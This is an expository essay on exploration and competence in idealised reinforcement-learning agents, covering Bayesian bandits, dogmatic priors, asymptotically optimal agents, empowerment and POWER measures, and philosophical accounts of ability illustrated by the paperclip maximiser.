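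## Proofs that an ideal agent may leave states unexplored

An agent may have all the memory and practice it needs to visit a state and still do better by staying away. The agent that knew the sequence at the two-button lock stayed away because pressing the buttons would have lost it more reward than opening the door would have gained. The choice is harder for an agent that does not know what it would find, since it may have to go there to find out. Theorists study this choice with an idealised agent that has unlimited computing power. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each way its environment might be, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and always takes the course of action with the highest expected reward. Even this agent may leave states unexplored forever.

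### When a single trial is worth its cost

Suppose an agent chooses between two options at every step. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky option gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns probability p to its always giving 1. The agent values a reward t steps away at gᵗ times its size, where g is the discount factor.

If the agent never tries the risky option, its total discounted reward is 0.5/(1 − g). If it tries the option once and then keeps to whichever option is better, it can expect

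p · 1/(1 − g) + (1 − p) · 0.5g/(1 − g)

The trial is worthwhile if the second amount is larger than the first. Multiplying both by 1 − g gives p + 0.5g(1 − p) > 0.5, which simplifies to

p > (1 − g)/(2 − g)

The threshold is about 0.091 for g = 0.9 and about 0.0099 for g = 0.99. At p = 0.05, an agent with g = 0.99 therefore tries the risky option on its first step, while an agent with g = 0.9 never does. The second agent's choice stays the same over time because taking the safe option gives it no information about the risky one. The two agents have the same abilities and beliefs and differ only in patience.

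A deadline has a similar effect. If the agent does not discount but has only T steps left, the condition becomes p > 1/(T + 1), so at p = 0.05 the trial is worthwhile with 20 steps left but not with 10. (People, too, tend to explore more when they have more choices ahead of them.)

An evaluator who sees an agent keep to the safe option can't tell whether it is impatient or pessimistic, because an agent with g = 0.99 also avoids the risky option if it thinks p is only 0.005. Lowering the safe payment would show that both agents can choose the risky option but would hardly distinguish them, because the impatient agent switches when the payment falls below about 0.34 and the pessimistic one at about 0.33.

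In this example, one trial shows the agent which option is better, because the risky option never changes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which it may change. The safe option again gives a reward of 0.5, and g is 0.9. The risky option gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the reward staying at 0 forever, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, counting from 0. There is a ¼ chance that the risky option gives 1 from the beginning, and trying it once at step 0 raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to 0.5875, on a scale where 1 means full reward at every step.

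If a trial at step 100 fails, the chance that the option will ever give double reward falls to 1/103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. By the same arithmetic, the agent stops after any failure from step 9 onward, so it makes at most ten failed trials in its life. If the option starts giving double reward at step 5,000, the agent never receives it, although it was right to stop given what it knew.

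### Optimal learners that settle on the worse option

When rewards are partly random, bad luck can also make an ideal agent give up on the better option. Suppose the safe option still pays 0.5, while the other pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise. At the start, the agent regards every value of that probability as equally likely. If its first two trials fail, its estimate falls to ¼. Even if one more trial could reveal the true probability exactly, that trial would be worth only

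0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.516 ≈ 0.489

at g = 0.9, where 0.516 is what the agent could expect per step if it knew which option was better. This is less than 0.5, so the agent keeps to the safe option from then on. If the true probability is 0.7, the first two trials both fail 9% of the time, and the agent then never finds out that it left the better option. At g = 0.99 it may persist a little longer, but four failures at the start are certainly enough to make it stop, and these happen 0.8% of the time.

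Problems of this kind are called bandits, after the slot machine, and their options are called arms. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) defines learning as complete if the agent is certain to identify the better arm in unlimited time. To do this, the agent must try each arm infinitely often.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. The seller picks from a finite list of prices and learns from the resulting sales. Rothschild found that, in general, a seller who discounts future profit and follows the optimal policy is not certain to ever learn everything about demand, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the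 result to a broader class of bandits, in which an optimal learner that discounts settles on the worse arm with positive probability.

If the arms are independent, an optimal policy is to compute a number for each arm from that arm's record alone (the Gittins index) and always choose the arm with the highest number. An arm's number changes only when the agent tries that arm. So if a run of failures pushes the better arm's number below the worse arm's, the agent will return to the better arm only if the worse arm's number later falls below it, which may never happen.

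Jacko adds the correction that learning is incomplete only because the agent discounts. The evidence is a theorem from Kelly's *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* (1981), which covers arms that either succeed or fail and whose success rates come independently from the same distribution. Under a mild condition on that distribution, the optimal policy approaches a simple rule as g approaches 1. The agent picks the arm with the fewest failures and breaks ties in favour of the arm with the most successes. Learning is complete under this rule because any arm that sometimes fails will eventually have more failures than the other arm, and the agent must then switch back.

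For any fixed g below 1, however, the agent eventually departs from the rule of least failures. Jacko describes an optimal policy that starts with this rule, moves further and further away from it, and finally chooses the same arm forever.

Complete learning can also lower an agent's success rate. If the arms succeed 70% and 50% of the time, an agent that followed the rule of least failures forever would keep the number of failures on each arm roughly equal. It would therefore choose the worse arm three eighths of the time and average 0.625 successes per step instead of a possible 0.7. An agent that cares only about its long-run average can avoid this loss by returning to the worse-looking arm more and more rarely, without ever stopping.

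Whether learning is incomplete also depends on how much one option reveals about the others. In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis studied arms whose payoffs all depend on a single unknown number. If every arm carries some information about this number, the agent learns it whichever arms it chooses, and the optimal policy settles on the best arm with probability 1, even with discounting. The result fails if one arm reveals nothing, like the safe option in the examples above. The agent may then choose that arm forever even though another is better.

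Harrison and colleagues show how a seller can get stuck in this way. Suppose the chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x, and the seller does not know which. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so the seller cannot learn which is correct by charging that price. A seller who gives probability ⅔ to the second formula, and considers only revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. Its beliefs and its price then never change. It earns an average of 0.5 per customer, while the best price would earn about 0.544 under the first formula and 0.533 under the second. McLennan had shown in 1984 that a seller with an optimal discounted policy, which takes future customers into account, can also end up at such a price.

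### A prior that makes almost any policy optimal

The agents so far had fairly ordinary priors, but an ideal agent with an unusual prior may refuse to explore at all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined fifteen years earlier. AIXI's prior gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate. AIXI may still refuse to explore, depending on how large those probabilities are.

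Take any computable policy π, such as "always press A", and any such prior, which we can call ξ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted reward on the same scale. Leike and Hutter build what they call a dogmatic prior as follows:

1. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to "hell", where every later reward is 0.
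2. They choose a small number ε and form a new prior that gives weight ½ to ν and weight ε/2 to ξ. Every computable environment still has positive probability.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations. Nothing it sees can count against ν, which keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε) of its belief.
4. If the agent departs from π, it expects 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. The departure is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
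5. If following π is worth more than ε, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the agent is 99% sure that any departure leads to hell. It will press B only if it expects 0.01 or less from pressing A. Pressing B is the only way to test its belief about hell, and the agent considers that far too dangerous.

The theorem applies only if the policy π is computable, the numbers of possible actions and observations are finite, and the agent has followed π up to now. The value of following π must also stay above ε. If it falls lower, the agent has little to lose by deviating from π, and may do so.

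If the agent has a finite lifetime, the last condition can always be met. The agent could experience only finitely many histories, and following π has some positive value after each of them, so ε can be set below all of these values. The computability condition is also met, because a finite list of instructions is always computable. So for every policy, there is a prior under which it is the only optimal one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a later version of the proof for deterministic policies.

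Leike and Hutter also construct a single prior under which all policies are equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. For two buttons, this prior amounts to believing that a separate coin toss at each step determines whether the buttons are swapped. Pressing A then has the same prospects as pressing B, whatever the agent has seen so far.

An evaluator therefore cannot conclude from behaviour alone that an agent was irrational. Any record of behaviour is finite, so there is always some prior under which an ideal agent would have done the same. The evaluator also has to know or assume something about the agent's beliefs.

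In the two-option example, the evaluator would need to know only a little about the agent, because the threshold (1 − g)/(2 − g) is never more than ½. If the evaluator could make sure that the agent gave the risky option more than an even chance and wanted the payments, no discount factor would justify its refusal to try. Telling the agent the odds is not enough, because it may not believe them.

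One might instead rule out strange priors by requiring priors to be simple. Leike and Hutter consider limiting the extra program length needed to describe one prior in terms of another, but they object that the result still depends on the prior one starts from. Such a limit would also exclude complicated dogmas more readily than simple ones. The extra length needed for a dogmatic prior depends mainly on the length of the shortest description of π, which is very short for a habit like "always press A".

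An agent with a dogmatic prior can be rational and still do badly. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but its prior keeps it on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. An evaluator measuring how well the agent predicts can reasonably give it a low score. The theorem rules out only the conclusion that the agent reasoned badly from its beliefs.

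The threat of hell does not always work. It has no effect if the agent cares only about the next reward, and in that case AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences whatever its prior. It also fails if the agent looks further ahead as time goes on and considers only environments in which it can recover from every mistake.

### Agents that must try everything

Since an ideal Bayesian agent may keep a bad prior forever, some theorists have looked for a standard that does not depend on the prior. One candidate is asymptotic optimality. Let V_π(h) be the value of the agent's policy after history h, and let V*(h) be the highest value any policy could have from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, with probability 1,

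V*(h) − V_π(h) → 0 as the history grows longer

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time goes to zero. Both definitions compare the agent's performance with the best it could do from where it is now. An agent in a trap that gives zero reward whatever the agent does is therefore acting optimally. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet the weak standard by walking into traps.

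AIXI does not meet even the weak standard, because it may stop exploring too soon. No deterministic agent can meet the strong standard. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) found the first agent that meets the strong standard, provided that the agent does not become ever more farsighted. The agent, called Inq for "inquisitive", explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Randomness helps because an agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping. For example, if it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the probability goes to zero, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit.

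A year later, the same three researchers proved that agents of this kind eventually fare badly. Their theorem assumes what they call "No Heaven", meaning that the true environment offers no way to obtain near-maximal reward forever. More exactly, the value of the agent's position must not keep returning arbitrarily close to 1. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

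An event remains accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. At each opportunity, following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps must cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. The event becomes inaccessible when these opportunities stop.

The event can be the agent's own destruction. The agent will then either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world has so many ways to destroy itself that it could hardly lose them all without losing most of its other abilities too. They admit that destruction, on some definitions, might become inaccessible for stranger reasons that are not really incapacitation.

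Their proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent tries some course of action, say, five times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Now imagine an environment identical to the real one, except that the sixth attempt leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1. This environment is computable, so the agent must become near-optimal there too. But the agent sees exactly what it sees in the real environment, so it behaves the same way and never makes the sixth attempt. Each time the opportunity comes up, it passes over a value of 1 for one that, by the No Heaven assumption, stays clearly below 1. The difference never goes to zero, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

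The agent therefore tries every computable course of action infinitely often, provided the opportunity keeps recurring. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. With ε = 1/1,000, the chance of survival is at most about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

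A version of the theorem in which opportunities arise in a fixed share of steps also holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. According to Cohen and colleagues, the results apply to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even without the No Heaven assumption.

If the event is a visit to a particular state, the theorem means that the agent will visit that state unless it runs out of opportunities. If a state stays accessible forever and the agent never visits it, the agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal. Evaluators cannot use this as a test, however, because the theorem sets no deadline for the visit.

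The heaven in this proof, like the hell in the dogmatic prior, is an extreme outcome that only an experiment could rule out. A Bayesian agent can give heaven a tiny probability and decline the experiment, as the agent in the two-option example does when p is below the threshold. An asymptotically optimal agent can't dismiss heaven, because it has to do well in every computable environment, however unlikely. This seems to me too strong to be a requirement of rationality. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never be certain that he couldn't.

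### Environments where mistakes can be undone

Most work on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is communicating (or "ergodic", as Cohen and colleagues put it). The agent can then keep exploring without losing much reward in the long run. Leike proved that, under some minor conditions on discounting, an asymptotically optimal agent's average regret per step goes to zero in environments where the agent can recover from mistakes. Where traps exist, no agent can guarantee this in general, since one early mistake may permanently reduce its reward.

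Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming every mistake is reversible is a poor basis for designing agents for dangerous environments. Many simplifying assumptions do little harm when they are slightly wrong. For example, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only a little worse with another. But an algorithm that assumes all mistakes are reversible has no incentive to avoid irreversible ones, so it may fail completely when it meets one. This is an objection to the choice of agent rather than to the mathematics, since the usual guarantees remain correct wherever the agent can recover.

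### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing asymptotic optimality with the more modest aim of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, has a prior over environments and another over its mentor's possible policies. At each step it either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

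They prove that the probability of Mentee handing over control to the mentor goes to zero, and that in the limit Mentee's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. The probability goes to zero because Mentee's priors contain only a finite amount of uncertainty. If Mentee kept handing over control with more than some fixed probability, it would keep gaining information at a steady rate and eventually exceed that finite amount, which is impossible. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would change its policy if its own earned less. The proof requires that Mentee does not become ever more farsighted, and that the mentor's true policy is among those it considers.

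The mentor need not be especially good at the task, but the designers must trust it not to cause a disaster. Even then, the proof does not show that Mentee is safe overall, because when Mentee acts on its own judgement, it may still enter a trap that it wrongly considers harmless.

The researchers tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid containing walls, dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and traps that, once entered, subtracted 30 from the reward at every step forever. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor had the traps' locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose its action on only about 7% of steps.

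The comparison with the other three agents is somewhat uneven, since none of them had a mentor who knew where the traps were, and much of Mentee's advantage must have come from that knowledge. The comparison with the mentor is more informative, because it shows that the agent can learn which places to avoid from someone who isn't looking for rewards, and then find the rewards itself.

Cohen and colleagues compare this arrangement to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that most mistakes are reversible, so the child may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the child is on her own, she should know enough to recognise which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

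## Definitions of competence based on reachable states, and the problem of fixed goals

Even an ideal agent may avoid a state it could reach, so a list of visited states is a poor measure of competence. Several researchers have instead tried to measure how many states or goals an agent could attain. Some of their measures describe the best that any agent could do from a given position. Others describe one particular agent, and these are problematic when the agent has a goal it never gives up.

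### Empowerment and POWER

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. They borrowed the idea of channel capacity from communications engineering, where it means the most information that a line can carry. Here the agent's actions are the message sent, and the state that follows is the message received:

empowerment(s) = max over p of I(A; S′), starting from s

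A is a series of actions, S′ is the later state (or what the agent observes of it), and p is a way of choosing A at random. I(A; S′) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that someone who sees S′ learns about A. If every series of actions has one fixed result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

Suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. In the centre, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so its five actions lead to only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

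When results are partly random, counting the possible results isn't enough to measure empowerment. Suppose two buttons each light a different lamp, but the wrong lamp comes on 10% of the time. Either button can light either lamp, yet the empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the right lamp always came on. If the wrong lamp came on half the time, the choice of button would make no difference and the empowerment would be zero.

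Alex Turner and colleagues defined a related measure, written POWER in capitals, that averages over goals. It imagines an agent that does not yet know what its reward will be, and asks how well placed it is:

POWER(s) = (1 − g)/g · E[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, E is the average over such draws, and g is the discount factor. V*_R(s) is the discounted reward that the best policy for R would collect from s onward. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward at the agent's current state, and the factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

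Suppose each cell's reward on the grid is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. If g is close to 0, only the next step matters, so the agent collects the best reward it can reach in one step. With k cells in reach, that reward averages k/(k + 1). If g is close to 1, the agent can walk to the best of all nine cells and stay there.

| Position | Empowerment, one step | Empowerment, two steps | Empowerment, four steps | POWER, g near 0 | POWER, g near 1 |
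|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2.32 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Middle of a side | 2.00 | 2.81 | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Corner | 1.58 | 2.58 | 3.17 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With four or more steps, every position on this grid is equally good, so the centre has an advantage only when the agent has fewer steps.

Both measures describe what an optimal agent could do from a position, not what a given agent can do. A series of 30 presses from the start of the two-button lock of length 30 can end at any position from 0 to 30, so the empowerment there is log₂ 31 = 4.95 bits. It is the same for an agent that knows the sequence and one that presses at random. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the measure concerns potential influence, and that the agent need not choose its actions with the probabilities that achieve the maximum. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical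 Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent's body and its environment.

A critic in an online discussion of POWER pointed out that if power means having options, babies have more of it than adults, because every decision closes off some futures. The conclusion sounds absurd because a baby cannot follow the policies that lead to most of those futures.

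### Influence that serves no goal

An agent can also have a lot of influence over things that are useless to it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an agent can have high empowerment and no chance of attaining its goal. In the paper's example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to attain it, and a robot decides which controls will respond to her. If the robot turns on a board of seven switches, she can flip one switch or none at each step. That allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but none of them achieves any of the goals. If the robot turns on the goal controls instead, she can attain any one goal at any of the three steps, or none. That allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, but she is certain to attain whichever goal she has. A robot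 that tried to maximise her empowerment would therefore turn on the switches.

The paper compares empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, which is based on the probability that a person would attain a given goal if she pursued it. To calculate individual power, they raise this probability to a fixed exponent for each candidate goal, add the results, and take the logarithm. The probability depends on the policy she would follow, so a less skilled person has less power in the same position. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, empowerment and individual power ranked only about 79% of pairs of states in the same order, even though every outcome was a possible goal and the simulated person always chose the best action.

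Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also describe a person with two goals whose controls work 90% of the time until someone swaps them. An observer who knows about the swap can still tell from the outcomes which goal she is pursuing, just as well as before, but she now never attains it. A measure of competence therefore has to compare each result with the goal the agent was pursuing, rather than only check that the agent can bring about many different results. But her score of zero makes her look more helpless than she is, since telling her about the swap would restore her success rate.

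### Competence relative to the best possible agent

A low success rate may reflect a hard goal and not a poor agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow for this by comparing the agent with the best policy for each goal. They consider agents that accept a goal as an input, as a satnav accepts a destination. An agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if

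P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · max over π of P(π achieves ψ), for every goal ψ of depth at most n

The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal's depth is the number of these sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine, or find an engineer and alert her. If the best possible robot would manage one or the other 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 75% as often, which is 60% of the time. If a goal is impossible, even the best possible agent would achieve it 0% of the time, so failing to achieve it doesn't count against an agent.

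The definition makes strong assumptions about the environment. The environment must be communicating, so it has no traps, and it must have finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities must never change, and the agent must see the whole state.

Goals limit an agent's time only through their depth. On the lock of length 30, an agent that tried all the sequences one after another would achieve the goal "eventually open" with certainty, although it might need billions of presses. Testing it on the goal "advance one place at each of the next 30 presses" would show how slow it is, but that goal has depth 30. A guarantee for shallow goals is therefore little evidence of how fast an agent is.

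The bound is also very strict because it must hold for every goal. One complete failure makes δ equal to 1, the same score as an agent that never achieves anything. This happened in the paper's own experiments, where Richens and colleagues trained agents on random moves in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth tested, each agent failed completely at some goals. With more training data, however, the agents could handle deeper goals while keeping their average shortfall within 4%. The average is more useful to an evaluator, although it depends on which goals are in the test.

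The paper's main theorem connects competence with knowledge. If an agent meets the bound for some n above 1, one can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The method gives the agent an either-or goal with two incompatible parts, and its choice of action shows which part has the better prospects. The error in each estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

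An agent that does at least half as well as possible on all goals up to depth 101 must therefore encode a probability of ½ to within 0.1, but one that is optimal only for goals about the very next step need not encode any such probability. An agent may also know its environment well but plan badly, so failing at a goal does not prove that it lacked the knowledge to achieve it.

### Discovering what a black-box agent can do

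A user who is handed an unfamiliar agent may not know which goals to test. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, developed a method that draws up the list from the agent's behaviour. They distinguish an agent's actions, such as the keystrokes in a video game, from its capabilities, such as defeating a monster. Two agents with the same keys can have different capabilities if one of them plans better. The method needs the agent, a simulator, and a vocabulary of conditions that the user understands, such as "the monster is alive". It has three stages:

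1. The evaluator gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a target state, and records the states it passes through.
2. A program translates these records into the user's vocabulary. Every change it finds, such as the monster going from alive to not alive, becomes a candidate capability.
3. For each candidate, the program works out what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. It finds a test on which two possible descriptions disagree, asks the agent to get from one state to another, and discards the description that turns out to be wrong.

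The result reads like a line from a manual: if the player is next to the monster, the player can defeat it.

Verma and colleagues prove that, with unlimited records, the method finds every capability with probability 1. The proof requires that each capability has some chance of appearing in the records, and that the environment is deterministic, fully observable, and described well enough by the user's vocabulary. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) extends the approach to environments with randomness. It first finds which results are possible, without considering their probabilities.

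The condition about the records is the weak point in any argument that a capability is absent. If a capability appears in one record in a million, a thousand records have about a 0.1% chance of containing it. If the agent never has occasion to use the capability, no number of records will show it. Random tasks help if the agent accepts them, because they push it towards states it might not choose by itself.

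The experiments compared search agents, which look for a route to whatever state the evaluator names, with policy agents, which follow rules written in advance. Many requests failed on the policy agents because the requested states were not on the path their rules prescribed. The method correctly records that such an agent did not reach the state, but whether this makes the agent less competent is disputed.

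### The paperclip maximiser

The dispute usually concerns a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent whose only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. In online discussions of AI safety, someone proposed measuring an agent's capability by the range of states it can successfully navigate towards. Another participant asked whether a paperclip maximiser can navigate towards states without many paperclips. It never will, however skilled it is, so it seems to score lower on this measure because of its goal.

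One reply is to divide the agent into a goal and everything else. The paperclip maximiser's knowledge of physics and its ability to plan would serve other goals too, so the rest of the agent could reach many states that the agent as a whole never seeks. Similarly, a satnav that has only directed its owner home can still find the way to the airport, because the destination is separate from the map and the route-finding. On this view, the maximiser is no less competent than an otherwise identical agent with the opposite goal.

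The counter-reply is that some agents cannot be separated into a goal and an ability to pursue it. An engineer might build a maximiser that is extremely badly suited to anything except making paperclips, and most people would still call it powerful if it made enough of them. Similarly, a player who followed a printed table giving one winning move for every chess position would play perfectly, but the table would be almost no help to a player who wanted to lose as quickly as possible. No part of the table holds the goal of winning, so there is no goal to replace.

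Another reply is that an agent could count as able to reach a state if reinforcement learning, with that state as the goal, would lead it to a policy that reliably gets there. This covers agents that have no separable goal, but it measures what the agent could become. Even a very poor agent may become a good one with enough training, so the definition needs a limit on the amount of training.

An evaluator may also be able to test the maximiser without changing its goal, by offering it paperclips. If the evaluator could credibly promise it a million paperclips tomorrow in exchange for an hour without any today, it would try to clear them away, and the evaluator would see whether it knew how. This works because even a state that the agent dislikes can be a step towards something it wants. The offer works only for temporary states, because no number of paperclips could compensate the maximiser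 for a world that never has any again. The agent must also believe the offer, and one with a dogmatic prior might not.

No single verdict follows from these replies, because they concern different kinds of agent. If a paperclip maximiser's goal can be replaced, the fact that it avoids paperclip-free states is no evidence of incompetence. The chess table does lack the ability to lose quickly, but this does not make it any worse at winning. So it seems better to call an agent competent for a certain range of goals, and to say whether that range includes only the goals it has or also goals it could be given.

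### Focus, or trying without succeeding

If competence and goals are separate, it should be possible to measure how hard an agent is trying without measuring how well it does. *Focus* (adamShimi, 2020) proposes a way to do this. Its example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players but consistently loses to its successor, AlphaZero. It would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo is not trying to win those games.

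A goal here is a set of states. An agent's focus on a goal is high if its policy is close to any policy that reinforcement learning produces when the reward is 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. For deterministic policies, the distance can be the number of states in which the two choose different actions. The policies used for comparison include the clumsy ones from early in training, so a beginner and a champion can both be highly focused on winning.

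adamShimi himself noted that the collection needs a minimum amount of training. Any policy at all can serve as the starting point for learning, so with no minimum every agent would be perfectly focused on every goal. He suggested requiring the learner to have updated its estimate for every state at least once. Joe Collman replied that a Go player who had visited every position would be extremely capable, which brings competence back in. Rohin Shah gave another example. Someone who wants to eat sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit, and it is bitter. A learner that had already updated on every state would know not to eat it, so the definition penalises a reasonable attempt.

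Measuring focus by the distance between policies creates another problem. Michele Campolo described a row of N states in which an agent can either move forward one state or return to the start. One agent learns to reach state k, and another learns to reach state k + 1. Their policies differ only at state k, where the first turns back and the second goes on. With N = 1,000, they agree in 99.9% of states, so each has almost perfect focus on the other's goal, yet the first agent never reaches state k + 1. The definition of focus deliberately leaves out such failures, but here focus also can't be used to tell which state the agent was aiming for.

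Broader goals make this problem worse. As Collman pointed out, an agent that only ever fetches bananas is also perfectly focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". He proposed testing the agent in many environments, including one with no bananas and a chess position that it could win in one move. If the agent could play chess but ignored the board, that would show it did not have the broader goal. An agent that could not play chess might ignore the board even if it had that goal, so the test would give the wrong result.

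Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find the same confusion in other measures based on behaviour. One such measure is how well an observer could predict a mouse's moves by assuming that it wants cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. A stone in the mouse's place cannot move, so its behaviour is trivially the best available to it. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up there whichever way it turns, so reaching that state is evidence of neither desire nor skill. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The examples support a weaker conclusion, that nobody can measure it in environments where the agent's choices make no difference.

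In a comment, a user called xuan draws a more practical distinction between competence and effort. For an agent that plans by searching through possible moves, competence is roughly how well it judges which moves are promising, and effort is roughly how much computation it uses on the search. More of one can make up for less of the other, so an agent that fails might succeed if it searched for longer.

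### What the agent would do if it tried

Philosophers have had much the same argument about people. The reply that a paperclip maximiser could reach other states if it wanted to applies the conditional analysis, on which an agent has an ability if it would succeed if it tried. A forum post titled *Followup to* turns this into a test, which asks what would have to change for someone to do a thing they don't do. If they would need a lesson, a tool or a different body, they can't do it, whereas if an argument or a payment would be enough, they don't want to. For example, the post's author would wreck Instagram if he had the passwords, and would crush his own finger for enough money. Some actions need both kinds of change. To play the guitar, he would need an instrument and an incentive to start learning.

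The test has an uncomfortable result when no incentive is large enough. The author expects that his survival instinct would stop him from cutting his own jugular vein, even if surgeons were ready to save him and the reward were enormous, so he counts this as something he cannot do, although it would be physically easy. A commenter gave the similar example of a smoker who wants to quit but also wants a cigarette. If "wanting to quit" means having a stronger urge to quit than to smoke, the smoker would succeed if he wanted to. If it means wishing to be rid of the urge to smoke, he already wants to quit and still fails.

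The standard example of this problem is Lehrer's man, whose aversion to red sweets stops him from choosing to take one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two attempts to repair the analysis. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that make the action reasonable, but Lehrer's man cannot have the desire either. Christopher Peacocke added a condition that the agent's trying must be a real prospect, one that others couldn't safely rule out. This handles a permanent aversion but not one that comes and goes like a mood. In that case the man might easily have tried, yet he can't take a sweet while the mood lasts. Some philosophers now describe an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that some of the old problems return.

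The paperclip maximiser resembles Lehrer's man if its goal is a permanent part of it. It would reach the paperclip-free state if it tried, but it is unable to try. It therefore counts as able under the conditional analysis and unable under Lehrer's objection. This difference matters less to an evaluator who states their assumptions. Changing an agent's goal immediately makes it dangerous or useful if it lacked only the desire, but not if it lacked the skill.

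Success does not prove ability either. Anthony Kenny observed that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without being able to hit it. In another of his examples, a person can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but can't pick a red one on request. The measure used by Richens and colleagues compares an agent with the best possible agent, so it would rate this person as perfect, because nobody can do better than even odds at picking a red card blind. That is a reasonable judgement of her skill, but it would be misleading to tell someone who needed a red card that she could pick one.

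### Attempts by machine learning models

Harding and Sharadin adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning models, where it is even less clear what trying would be. On their account, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each word of the answer. The account does not require the model to have intentions.

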